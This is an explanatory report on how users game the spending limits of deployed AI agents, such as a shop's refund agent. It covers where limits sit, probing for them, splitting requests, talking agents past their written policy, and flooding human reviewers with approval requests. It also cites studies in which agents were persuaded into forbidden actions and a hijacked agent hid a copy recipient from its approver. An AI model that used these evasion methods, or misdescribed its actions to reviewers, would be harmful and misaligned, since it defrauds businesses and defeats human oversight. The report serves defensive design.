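# How users learn to game autonomy thresholds in deployed AI agents

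## What an autonomy threshold is and why a fixed one invites gaming

An autonomy threshold is the highest amount of money or level of risk at which an AI agent may act without a person's approval. Companies set one when they let software pay refunds, settle insurance claims or send payments. The agent handles requests under the limit by itself, usually in seconds, and escalates anything above it to a human reviewer. Users who learn the limit can shape their requests to stay under it.

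In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The guide excludes simple chatbots, which use a language model but don't let it control the steps of a task. A simple chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order, decide whether the policy covers it and send the money.

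The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes four degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent asks before each significant step, such as any payment. In the third, it asks only at critical points, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount". In the fourth, it never asks, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. A company that sets an autonomy threshold has nominally chosen the third degree, but its agent works at the fourth for every request under the limit.

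Companies let agents take some actions without review because human attention is limited. IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* says that when every action goes to a reviewer, reviewers begin to approve without looking. OpenAI lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that need human oversight until confidence in the agent grows, which implies that small refunds may not need it.

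The example used throughout is a shop's agent that answers refund requests in a chat window. It refunds up to $100 on its own and escalates anything larger to an employee. Similar agents exist, at least as designs. DBOS, a maker of workflow software, offers a sample customer-service agent that emails an administrator when the order being refunded is above a cost threshold. On Shopify's developer forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200* describes a planned agent that would let merchants drop manual approval below roughly that sum. The planned safeguards were a cap on each refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and tamper-evident receipts. None of them tracks the total refunded to one customer, and the pause would not trigger if the agent paid a false claim without errors.

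### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit applies to each request separately. In *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial for AWS's agent platform, the developer builds a refund tool and adds a one-line rule that permits refunds under $1,000. A test refund of $500 goes through, while one of $2,000 is refused without reaching a reviewer. The rule is therefore strictly a cap, and a company that wants escalation has to build it separately.

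A rule of this type doesn't keep track of earlier requests. In Cedar, Amazon's rule language, the outcome of each rule depends only on who is asking, what action they want to take, what resource it involves, and details that come with the request, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Ten refunds of $90 therefore pass as easily as one, unless something outside the rule keeps a running total.

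The payment company Stripe lets merchants require a reviewer's approval for some refunds. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator can require approval when a refund exceeds a chosen amount, when it is made with an agent's credentials rather than an employee's, or when too many requests arrive within a set time. Refunds that an agent initiates need approval by default, but the administrator can edit or delete that rule. A merchant who wants the $100 arrangement therefore has to loosen the default.

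Other limits apply to a whole session. In an example from AWS's *Create a payment session*, an agent gets a budget of $100 and 60 minutes to spend it. When either runs out, the platform denies further payments within that session. The protection therefore depends on controlling who can open another session.

A cumulative limit caps the total over a period, an account or a group. The open standard in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* limits single payments with its "Amount Range" and total spending with its "Budget". To apply the Budget, the verifier adds the requested amount to everything already spent under the same authorisation and approves the payment only if the total stays within the maximum. AP2 restrains a buyer's own shopping agent, so it protects the buyer and not the shop, but a limit protecting the shop would use the same arithmetic. In *Provable Compliance* (2026),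 a proposal for recording proof that agents' payments followed the rules, a company's procurement agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month, so five payments of the maximum size use up the monthly limit.

Designers also have to choose what counts toward the total. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of delegated payments, notes that AP2 counts payments at approval and presentation, while the paper's own method counts settled payments, and that anyone combining the two needs an explicit mapping between them. In a real deployment described in IMDA's framework, the Hong Kong firm Terminal 3 runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each run, the human resources director declares a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries, which the company already knows, plus a margin.

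The last kind of limit uses a risk score or risk tier instead of a sum. AWS recommends combining fixed properties of an action (what it does and to what) with signals about the request, such as its frequency, time of day, origin and any recent anomalies. A $60 refund might then go to a reviewer because it is the customer's fourth that week. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent does some alone, does others while notifying an operator, and needs approval for the rest.

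A score threshold is harder to stay under than a dollar limit because users don't see the score or all of its inputs. They can still influence some of those inputs, though. AWS advises companies to revisit their thresholds periodically, but the signs it tells them to look for are reviewer fatigue and inefficient processes, not users who have worked out where the thresholds are.

### Deriving the limit from costs

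A company could pick $100 because it is a round number, or it could calculate the figure. Calculating it reveals the assumptions behind a fixed limit.

Suppose that reviewing one claim costs the shop c, that a share q of claims is false, and that review catches every false claim. If the agent pays a claim of size x without review, the shop loses x with probability q, an expected loss of qx. If an employee reviews the claim, the shop spends c and loses nothing more. Review pays for itself when qx is greater than c, that is, when

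x > c/q.

If a review costs $10 and one claim in ten is false, the break-even claim amount is $10/0.10 = $100. The shop should pay smaller claims without review and review larger ones.

| Size of each claim | Loss on 100 unreviewed claims, 10% false | Loss on 100 unreviewed claims, 40% false | Cost of reviewing 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $250 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $50 | $500 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
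| $100 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $150 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $1,000 |

Some of these assumptions make review look more worthwhile than it is, and correcting them raises the break-even amount without changing the form of the rule. If reviewers catch only 80% of false claims, the break-even amount rises to 10/(0.8 × 0.10) = $125. Many false claims are also only partly false. If a customer pads a genuine $60 claim to $90, the shop stands to lose only $30, which is another reason for a higher limit. A shop that cares about the time honest customers spend waiting would add that to c, which would also raise the limit.

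The shop's estimate of q is unreliable because it comes from claims filed when an employee read every one. Once the limit exists, people who file false claims have a reason to file them below it.

Suppose the shop used to receive 100 claims a month for $100 or less and 100 for more, with ten false claims in each group. If the ten people with large false claims ask for less once the shop introduces the $100 limit, the agent pays 110 small claims, of which 20 are false. The false share is 18%, and the break-even amount has dropped to $55. Then suppose forty people who never filed a false claim while an employee was reading the claims hear that nobody reads the small ones, and each files a small false claim. The agent pays 150 claims, 60 of them false. With q at 40%, the break-even amount is 10/0.40 = $25, so the shop would do better to review the claims between $25 and $100 that the agent now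 pays unread. On each $99 claim, the shop saves the $10 review but loses an expected $39.60.

The shop's records can make this hard to see. In the example, its reviewers now receive 90 large claims, all honest, while the false claims are in the group that nobody examines. The reviewers report that fraud has fallen to zero, and a manager who puts that figure into the formula will conclude that review is a waste and raise the limit.

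The shop also cannot solve the problem by recalculating once. At a limit of $25, a false claim earns so little that many people would stop making them, q would fall, and $25 would then be too low. There may be a limit between $25 and $100 that is consistent with the behaviour it produces, but the shop cannot find it using data from before the limit existed. Researchers study such problems in strategic classification, the theory of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule.

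### What a user gains by moving from $110 to $99

A fixed limit makes scrutiny jump at one amount rather than rise gradually. If the limit is $100, an employee fully reviews a claim for $100.01, but no one looks at a claim for $100.00. Someone making a false claim can therefore be sure of getting $100 by staying at the limit, but would get nothing by asking for a cent more.

A false claim for $110 goes to a reviewer. If the reviewer catches it, the user receives nothing, but if the same user asks for $99 instead, the agent pays. Asking for less can be worthwhile even when reviewers miss some false claims. If they catch a share d of them, the $110 claim brings in 110 × (1 − d) on average, so the $99 claim is better whenever d is above 10%. If reviewers catch 80%, and leaving penalties aside, a false claim sent to review would have to exceed $500 to bring in more on average than a safe $100.

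Gaming means changing a request to get a better decision without changing the facts that ought to decide it. A user can trim the amount, or split one large transaction into several that each stay below a limit, which is called structuring. Some bank customers do this to try to avoid the American requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000. A user who does not know the limit may first probe for it by making requests. If many users act on what they find, the shop's records should show bunching, which means more requests just below the limit than there would be if the limit did not exist.

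The size of the incentive depends on how sharp and how well known the jump is, and a shop can change both. It can pick the limit at random from a chosen range, so that $99 is no longer certain to be safe. Or it can fully check a random sample of requests, including some below the limit, so that small claims have a low but nonzero chance of review.

### Who trims a request

A spike of refund requests at $99 is not in itself evidence of fraud, because people with very different motives can make the same request. An agent's users may also include programs that people send to interact with it.

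Some are honest customers avoiding a delay. A customer with a valid $110 claim can get $99 now or $110 after an employee reviews it, and on Stripe a request may wait up to 14 days before it expires unanswered. The customer will trim the claim if avoiding the wait is worth more than $11 to them. This is gaming by the definition above, but it saves the shop $11 on the refund and $10 on the review, though it probably also annoys the customer. Honest trimming should quickly become rarer as claims get larger, because few people would give up $200 of a valid $300 refund to save a few days. But someone with a false claim that review would reject gains by trimming it to $99, however large the original claim.

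Opportunists are otherwise ordinary customers who pad or invent a claim when they believe nobody will check. They account for the forty new claims in the example and are the most likely to be deterred by a modest chance of an audit. They act mainly on their own orders, so what they have bought limits the damage each can do.

That bound is much weaker for organised groups. A group can hold many accounts, divide the probing among them, and share the limit once one member finds it. A limit of $100 per request barely restrains a group that files a hundred requests of $99 and collects $9,900. Rules that count per account do not help much either if accounts are easy to open.

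The mix of honest and dishonest requests in the spike at $99 matters more than the number of requests. If most come from honest users who are impatient with review, the sensible response is to speed up review, because tightening the limit would punish the wrong people. A shop cannot tell from the amounts alone how many of the requests are honest.

### What evidence exists

There are few public records of users gaming the limits of deployed AI agents. This is poor evidence of how often it happens, because a company that discovers the problem has no obvious reason to publicize it, and a successful attempt looks like a small, ordinary request in the logs. There is much more published guidance on agents, but it describes how to build limits, not what users did once the limits were in place.

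Laboratory tests of agents mostly address a related question. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment authorisation, tests whether restrictions on an agent's payments hold under pressure. At one level, the agent may charge at most $500, to a single approved recipient, under per-transaction and daily caps. At the levels used to compare systems, an agent fails if money reaches a recipient who is not on the approved list. Gaming, in the sense used here, consists of requests that break no restriction, such as asking the agent to send $499 to the approved recipient.

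Most of the useful evidence comes from older settings where people also faced light scrutiny on one side of a line and heavy scrutiny on the other, so it is good evidence about the basic incentive. Insurers have long paid small claims with little or no human examination, a practice called straight-through processing. Banks and tax authorities have seen people arrange transactions around published limits, and inspectorates have run experiments on whether the chance of a check changes behaviour.

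The older findings are a better guide to which way users will move than to how fast. People rarely file insurance claims, and when they do, they sign a declaration and wait. A customer talking to a shop's agent can get an answer in seconds and ask again the same evening. Learning that took years around a tax threshold could plausibly take days around a refund limit, though this is an inference from how the systems work, not a measured result.

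## What enforces the limit: model instructions, code and human reviewers

The shop in the running example can enforce its $100 limit through the instructions given to its language model, a separate program that checks each refund, or the employee who decides larger requests. Escalation needs the employee and at least one of the other two, because something has to detect that a request is over the limit. Users can argue with a model, give a program misleading facts, or wear out an employee, so how they try to get past the limit depends on which of these enforces it.

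### Limits in the model's instructions

The easiest limit to set up is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model. The sentence might tell the agent to refund up to $100 and pass anything larger to an employee. The model receives both this instruction and the customer's messages as text, and its reply depends on both. It usually follows the instruction, but if nothing else checks the refund, a conversation that leads the model to make an exception for one customer can result in a $150 refund.

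Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 manipulative customer messages on five models across ten kinds of customer service. Adjusted success rates ranged from 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. The models had no tools for moving money, and Zhang scored only their first replies, so a success means only that the model went along with the request in that reply.

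Whole conversations have produced higher rates. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play an airline customer who knows the company's policy and plans around it. Over conversations of up to 30 turns, this customer got GPT-4o to take a forbidden action in 70% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who simply asked. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 70% is now mainly of historical interest. The effect of repetition is probably more lasting. The chance of at least one success rose to 79% over two attempts and 84% over three, and a customer turned down by a shop's agent can often open a new chat and try again.

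Newer models still make mistakes when nobody is trying to trick them. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave models four attempts at each of 24 airline tasks in which the right response was to refuse. GPT 5.4 got all four right on 18 of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 23.

Real people had similar success with the shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly every customer was an employee. The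 model agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and put another agent above it as chief executive. That agent announced that all financial decisions needed its approval, so its role was much like that of a model reviewing escalated requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The chief executive turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts because it loses the whole sale. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

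Stricter prompts reduced the unwise discounts. It also helped to require the shopkeeper to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting on a new product. The employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, so weaker pressure may explain part of the improvement. When Anthropic handed the shopkeeper over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, the reporters found new ways to get things for free.

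Many of these customers were testing the agent on purpose, and the shop had no fixed autonomy threshold. Project Vend is therefore good evidence that people can talk an agent out of its pricing rules, but weak evidence of how many ordinary shoppers would try. By contrast, Anthropic gave the agent no way to make payments, so a human had to be involved in every purchase the shop made, whatever anyone told the agent.

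### Limits in code

To send money, a model has to produce a tool call, a structured request that names an action and its details, and a program can inspect that call before it reaches the payment system. In AWS's agent platform, a gateway outside the agent's own code evaluates every call that passes through it. The gateway blocks everything by default, and the developer writes rules that allow particular actions under particular conditions. AWS describes it as a checkpoint "the LLM can't circumvent". If a customer talks the model into a $150 refund that the rules don't allow, the gateway rejects the call. The customer's arguments don't affect that decision because the rules don't use the conversation as an input.

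AWS's Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments, which agents use to buy data and other online services, applies the same idea to the session budgets described earlier. It became generally available on August 18, 2026, according to the consultancy MetaCTO. The service checks each payment against the remaining budget before signing it, and if signing fails, the amount goes back into the budget. Like AP2's limits, these caps protect the buyer, so a shop would need an equivalent check on its refund tool.

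A check in code works only if the agent can't bypass it. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a fixed rule engine for agents that make cryptocurrency payments. It runs eight checks, including a limit per transaction, a budget, a list of allowed recipients and a review of first payments, and it refers any payment that fails a check to a person. Wang states that the guarantee is void if the agent can reach the payment-signing function directly. The agent must also be unable to write to the storage that holds the running totals, or a hijacked agent could reset its own budget. The engine takes the amount from the payment itself instead of trusting a figure the agent declares, and it escalates any payment it cannot parse. Wang presents the goal of blocking at least 90% of unauthorised transactions as a hypothesis to test.

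Even a check that nobody can bypass can use only the fields in the call. In one of AWS's test refunds, the call contains an order number, an amount of $750 and the reason "Defective product". A rule can compare the amount with a limit exactly, but it can't check whether the product is defective. If the model fills in the reason field, it will often repeat what the customer told it. If a shop's limit is $200 for defective goods and $100 for everything else, a customer who falsely convinces the model that a product is defective doubles the limit that the code enforces. The shop can reduce this risk by filling in fields from its own records where it has them, such as the price paid and the carrier's delivery status.

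Kang and colleagues work out how much a check loses by having only the call. Let A be the pending call, H the history of the conversation and earlier lookups, and Y a variable equal to 1 if the call complies with policy and 0 if it does not. Let p(H, A) be the probability that the call complies, given both. A check limited to the call assigns it a score g(A) between 0 and 1. If the error is the average squared difference between the score and Y, the smallest error that any such check can achieve is

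E[p(H, A)(1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

The left-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The right-hand term is the uncertainty added by leaving the history out, and a better rule based on the call alone cannot reduce it.

Suppose the shop's policy requires the agent to confirm with the carrier that a parcel is lost before refunding it. The agent makes the same $90 refund call in ten conversations but skips the confirmation in one. A check with access to the history can always identify the bad call, so its error is zero. Without the history, it can do no better than score every call 0.9, for an error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it has to answer yes or no, it must approve all ten or refuse all ten. This situation is common. Kang and colleagues broke one benchmark's airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depended on the dialogue or on an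 earlier lookup.

### A second model that reads the conversation

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuard to fill this gap. It places a second language model between the agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to change something, such as a booking, the second model reads the conversation, the company's written policy and a checklist for that type of action. It either allows the call or blocks it with a message telling the agent what is missing. Calls that only look things up are not checked.

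The main test used 50 simulated airline tasks. The agent attempted each one four times and got credit only if it succeeded every time. In each case the agent and the verifier were the same model. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, an existing system of fixed code checks that has no access to the conversation.

| Agent's model | Tasks passed, no extra check | With ToolGuard | With PolicyGuard | Time PolicyGuard added per task |
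|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 13 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 45 seconds |

ToolGuard made two of the three models worse overall because it blocked many legitimate changes. With PolicyGuard, every model passed all 24 tasks that called for a refusal. When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from a simpler version of the verifier, the agent's success rate on the 104 runs that called for a change fell from 26% to zero.

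The gains were much smaller in other kinds of customer service. With GPT 5.4, the share of tasks passed rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom. Of the 88 telecom tasks that called for a refusal, the agent passed nine, up from eight. A refund desk resembles the retail setting more than the airline one, so a shop may not see gains as large as the airline ones.

The extra check cost $0.35 to $0.80 per run of 50 tasks, or less than two cents per conversation, compared with $10 for an employee's review in the running example. The delay may matter more to customers. Using a smaller model as the verifier removed nearly all of the delay for GPT 5.4, but the share of tasks passed fell from 58% to 52%.

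Because PolicyGuard reads what the customer wrote, customers can try to persuade it too. Its instructions are to trust values confirmed by lookups and not the customer's claims. When simulated customers falsely said that a supervisor had approved their request, it passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks, down from all 24, while the agent alone passed 18. AWS advises against letting a language model exposed to the same untrusted content decide how risky a request is. It recommends that fixed rules determine the risk, with a model's assessment as an optional extra input.

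One of PolicyGuard's errors illustrates why the fixed rules should stay in place. The verifier accepted the agent's statement that a $200 gift card covered a $192 charge, and the simulated booking system then refused the payment because the balance was too low. Code is better at comparing numbers, while a model can judge whether the agent has followed the required steps.

PolicyGuard's verifier helped even though it shared the agent's underlying model, which also complicates the lesson of Project Vend. The most likely explanation is that PolicyGuard compared one action at a time with a written policy, while the AI chief executive in Anthropic's project had to decide how generous to be. Making the reviewer separate also seems to matter. When GPT 5.4 rechecked its own actions with the same policy and checklist, its score rose by 4 points, compared with 12 points with the separate verifier.

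### Human reviewers

Requests over the limit go to a human reviewer, and users could exploit reviewers' fatigue by sending so many that reviewers stop reading them properly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) is the most detailed recent study of this problem. It examines step-up authorisation, in which a system asks for a person's approval only when an action is risky. Every approver in the study was either a language model or a simple program with assumed error rates, so the results indicate how a system performs when reviewers make mistakes, but not how often real reviewers make them.

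The researchers built a gateway that intercepts an agent's risky actions. The gateway stores the exact action and shows the user, on a phone, a description generated from the action's own details. If the user approves, the phone signs the approval with a cryptographic key, and the gateway carries out only the stored action. If the agent then submits different details, the gateway reports a mismatch and does nothing. The researchers compared this design with eight other arrangements in 27,108 scripted trials, in which a hijacked agent tried to get harmful actions approved. Their main simulated approver checked the prominent details of each request and missed discrepancies at set rates, such as 20% for a changed name in an email address.

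In the flooding attack, the hijacked agent kept raising approval requests until one was approved. It succeeded every time when the number of requests was unlimited, and in 45% to 60% of trials when limits applied. The default settings allowed one pending request per session and six calls a minute, merged identical retries and locked the agent out after three denials. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the default settings runs from 39% to 78%.

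Simple arithmetic explains why the limits help only so much. If a reviewer wrongly approves each bad request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k requests gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a reviewer wrongly approves each request with 20% probability, an attacker who makes 20 requests has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. A lockout after three denials cuts that chance by about half, to 49%, which is still high. Cutting the reviewer's error rate to 5% would lower the chance for three requests to 14%.

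Developers may have to limit the number of pending approvals themselves. Kodathala and colleagues examined the software frameworks that developers use to run agents, and none of the seven in which they could measure flooding with approval requests had a cap. In five frameworks, the model could raise 20 requests in a single turn.

The flood in this study came from one hijacked agent in one session. A shop is more likely to face many customers, or one group with many accounts, each sending a few requests over the limit. A lockout after three denials would allow three chances per account, and it would also punish honest customers who keep asking because the first decision was wrong. AWS says the safe default for unanswered requests is normally to block them. That makes honest customers wait when the queue is full, but a shop that paid automatically after a deadline would reward anyone who managed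 to fill the queue.

Ordinary fatigue can do similar damage without an attack on the queue. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each approval request made the approver more likely to accept the next one. When the system asked about every action, 35% of attacks succeeded, and when it never asked, 62% did. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, with 25 points coming from actions the system allowed without asking and only about 6 from attacks that got past the approver. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the simulation does illustrate the trade-off in setting an autonomy threshold, since asking more often tires reviewers and asking less often lets more actions through unexamined.

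Reviewer fatigue also affects how the limit is calculated. In the running example, the break-even amount is $125 when reviewers catch 80% of false claims. If a flood of requests cuts the catch rate to 40%, the break-even amount doubles to $250. A manager who followed the formula would then raise the limit, and whoever had flooded the queue could get larger claims paid without review.

### What the reviewer sees and approves

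Even a rested reviewer can make bad decisions when given bad information. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 current language models act as approvers for 23 harmful requests. The models refused 30% of the requests when they read the agent's own description of each action, and 98% when they read the gateway's description. In one case, the agent addressed a report to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an outsider, and left the copy out of its description. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they saw the full list of recipients.

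With better descriptions, the models refused more harmless requests. They refused none when they read the agent's account, but 16% when they read the gateway's. Most of those refusals were reactions to placeholder text in the test messages, and without them the rate would have been about 2%.

In a shop, the agent is more likely to be misinformed than hijacked, but the risk is similar. An employee who reads only the agent's summary of a chat will accept whatever the customer got the agent to accept. The shop can instead show the employee the order record, the account's earlier refunds and the customer's own words. These don't establish whether a parcel arrived damaged, so accurate information helps less with refunds than it did with hidden recipients.

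The approval also has to apply to the exact refund that the employee saw. In four of the eight frameworks where Kodathala and colleagues could test this, an action could be changed after its approval. Standing approvals, which allow similar requests in future, reduce the number of decisions, but one careless click then covers many actions. With a simulated approver who accepted 30% of requests unread, attacks that tried to extend an earlier approval succeeded 30% of the time without standing approvals and 70% with them. AWS recommends tying each standing approval to a specific operation and either excluding high-risk actions or asking for regular reconfirmation.

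### What users can still game

Suppose the shop enforces the $100 limit in code, takes the fields from its own records where it can, and gives its reviewers accurate information and a manageable queue. A customer could then no longer talk the agent into an unreviewed $150 refund, and would gain much less by flooding the reviewers.

Users can still persuade the agent below the limit, where it decides whether to pay a claim. The code caps each payment at $100 but doesn't make persuasion less likely to work. A verifier such as PolicyGuard can catch an agent that skips a required step. But if the policy lets the agent accept a customer's word that a jar arrived broken, a false claim passes every check because the agent hasn't skipped a step.

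Customers can also split a payment into several requests, each below the threshold. In the step-up study, no form of approval stopped this unless the policy also capped the total.

Moving the limit into code may even make it easier to find. A model that follows written instructions is somewhat inconsistent, so a customer who gets $105 one day may fail to get $95 the next and learn little from either result. A rule in code treats the same amount the same way every time, so a customer who notices which requests go to an employee can work out the limit.

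## How users find the limit, and how probing can be noticed

A customer learns something about the limit from every refund request. If the shop's agent pays at once, the limit is at least the amount requested. If the agent passes the request to an employee, the limit is probably lower.

### How much each answer reveals

Suppose a customer knows only that the limit lies between $0 and $1,000. A request for $500 halves that range whatever the answer, and a request at the midpoint of what remains halves it again. After n answers, the range is 1,000/2ⁿ dollars wide. It takes eight answers to get the range below $5, to $3.91.

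With the shop's $100 limit, the eight requests would be for $500, $250, $125, $62.50, $93.75, $109.38, $101.56 and $97.66. The agent would escalate five and pay three, and the customer would know the limit is between $97.66 and $101.56. If all eight claims were false and reviewers caught the five they saw, the customer would still have collected $253.91. The shop would also have spent $50 on reviews.

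The calculation overestimates what customers can learn. A refund rarely exceeds the price of the order, so someone who has spent $60 can't find out what happens at $500. It also overestimates how many answers a customer needs, because companies tend to choose round numbers. A customer who assumes that the limit is a multiple of $50 has 20 candidates and needs at most five answers. The shop can remove that shortcut by choosing a limit that isn't a round number.

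Many users don't need to know the exact limit. Suppose the limit lies somewhere in a range w dollars wide, and the customer claims the lowest amount in that range to be safe. One more answer has a 50% chance of raising that safe amount by w/2 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average gain is w/4. After four answers w is $62.50, so a fifth adds about $16 on average to each later claim. Someone planning a single false claim may not bother, but a group planning a hundred would gain about $1,560.

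Eight people who share their answers need only one request each, but they have to take turns, because each amount depends on the previous answer. If all eight ask at once, their answers only divide the $1,000 range into nine parts of about $111 each. A single user who doesn't want to wait for slow replies has the same problem. In the table, a round is a batch of requests sent before any of them is answered.

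| Rounds | Fewest requests that locate the limit to within $5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 199 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 |

If the shop takes a week to answer, a group can find the limit in eight weeks with eight requests, or in two weeks with 27. The group must therefore either wait or send a burst of requests that the shop might notice. If an agent replies in seconds, the group can find the limit quickly with only eight requests.

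Unreliable answers also raise the number, whether they come from a model that applies its written limit inconsistently or from a risk score that sends a small claim to review for reasons unrelated to its size. If each answer is misleading with probability e, independently of the others, it carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information, where one bit is what a reliable yes or no can carry. At e = 10% this is 0.53 bits, and the customer needs about 14 answers on average. At 25% it is 0.19 bits, and the number rises to about 40. A little noise is a weak defence, and heavy noise would mean escalating many small honest claims and paying many large ones unread.

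### Where users get their answers

Users can learn about the limit without deliberately testing it. For example, a regular customer might get three small refunds in seconds and then wait two days for a larger one.

If the agent explains a refusal by saying that it can only approve refunds up to $100, the user learns the limit without searching for it, and learns more than eight yes-or-no answers would reveal. A model with the limit in its instructions may well give this explanation because it is helpful. Moving the limit into code keeps the figure out of the instructions, but the code's error message may contain it, and the agent may repeat that message to the customer. Card fraudsters already exploit reasons of this kind. According to Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?*, even a declined charge can confirm that a stolen card is real if the decline includes a specific code, and people who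 test cards by hand use those codes to adjust the details they enter.

Users can also learn the limit from other people's reports. One accurate post about which refunds are instant saves every reader from having to find the limit themselves, and pooling such reports is the main weakness of keeping a limit secret. Reports go out of date when the shop changes the limit.

Intermediaries may know more about the limit than any customer does. A car repair shop that prepares estimates for insurers could see dozens of claims a month and notice which ones insurers pay without sending anyone to look at the car. It doesn't have to probe, because it can learn this from its ordinary work. The shop also earns more from a larger bill, so it has a motive to write estimates just under the limit, and the car's owner may never learn that a limit exists. A returns service that handles refunds for many online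 shoppers could be in the same position.

Of these channels, only the user's own trials are sure to appear in the shop's records. A customer who read the limit on a forum makes one request, for $99, so the shop has no probing to notice.

### Why a probe costs so little

Suppose a customer claims $125 for a lamp that arrived intact. The agent replies that an employee will review the claim and may ask for photographs. The customer then writes back that the lamp works after all. No employee reviews the claim and the account shows no refusal, but the customer has learned that $125 is over the limit. Policyholders can test an insurer's limit in the same way if they can withdraw a claim as soon as the insurer starts asking questions.

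The shop can reduce this advantage by keeping withdrawn claims on the account's record and reviewing a sample of them. Most withdrawals are presumably honest, as when a customer finds the missing parcel at a neighbour's, so one withdrawal should count for very little. Several in a month, each made just after an escalation, would be more suspicious.

A customer may be able to probe for the limit by asking a chat agent how long a $90 refund would take and then asking the same about $150. Accurate answers would suggest whether the limit lies between those amounts, without the customer having to put a claim on record. Quoting the same maximum time for every amount would avoid revealing this.

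Someone who probes by hand still has to write the messages and read the replies, and an AI assistant can do both. The evidence from 2026 concerns criminals. Visa (2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents for tasks that included testing payment controls, which let them operate across languages and regions with less human effort. Visa also found that AI was making existing types of fraud faster, larger and more precise, rather than creating wholly new ones. The New Statesman's *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026) describes criminals using agents to test fraud controls continuously. In American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026), Visa's Michael Jabbara said that attackers now need far less technical expertise. Visa sells fraud protection, so it has an interest in describing the threat as large, but one would expect the threat to grow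 as attacks require less human work.

An ordinary customer's assistant could have the same effect without criminal intent. If the user tells it to get a refund as quickly as possible, it might respond to an escalation by trying a smaller amount, and the user might never know. This is an inference from what such assistants can do, and there are no public figures on how often it happens.

### Card testing, the parallel in payments

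Payment companies have long dealt with people who send small requests to learn something. Criminals test stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* explains that they use scripts to try many cards at once, either by making small payments or by saving the cards to an account. Saving a card usually leaves nothing on the cardholder's statement. The criminals then spend on the cards that work or sell them. In *Testing 1, 2, 3 … cents?*, Gersten (2024) describes a colleague at Mastercard who found charges of a few cents from businesses in other states, including one cent to a restaurant in Minnesota where she had never been.

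Card networks call automated probing "enumeration". Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines it as programmatic testing to guess a card's full number, security code or expiry date. VentureBeat's *How Visa is using generative AI to battle account fraud attacks* gives an older figure of $1.1 billion in losses in a year.

Visa's recent figures show more probing and smaller losses. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), the network blocked 13% more unique enumeration attacks in the second half of 2025, while losses from enumeration fell 16% compared with a year earlier. Visa recorded 35% more enumeration in the first half of 2026 than a year before. It blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous half-year, and losses fell 21.4% year on year. These are Visa's own numbers, and it credits its blocking for part of the decline.

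If that is right, a defender can make probing less profitable even as it becomes more common. But Visa can compare attempts across very many merchants, whereas a shop sees only its own customers. Visa also warns that attackers respond to strong controls by moving to weaker targets, and a newly installed refund agent could be one.

Card testing is also easier to notice than limit probing. Each test reveals something about only one card, so criminals need a new test for every card. Stripe has described sites that suddenly received thousands or even millions of tests. It notes that most attacks are obvious in a merchant's records as a spike in failed payments or in tiny purchases under nonsensical names. But a refund limit is usually the same for every customer, so eight answers are enough to find it, and the result holds until the shop changes the limit. An alarm set for card testing would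 miss those eight requests because they don't cause a spike.

### Less informative answers

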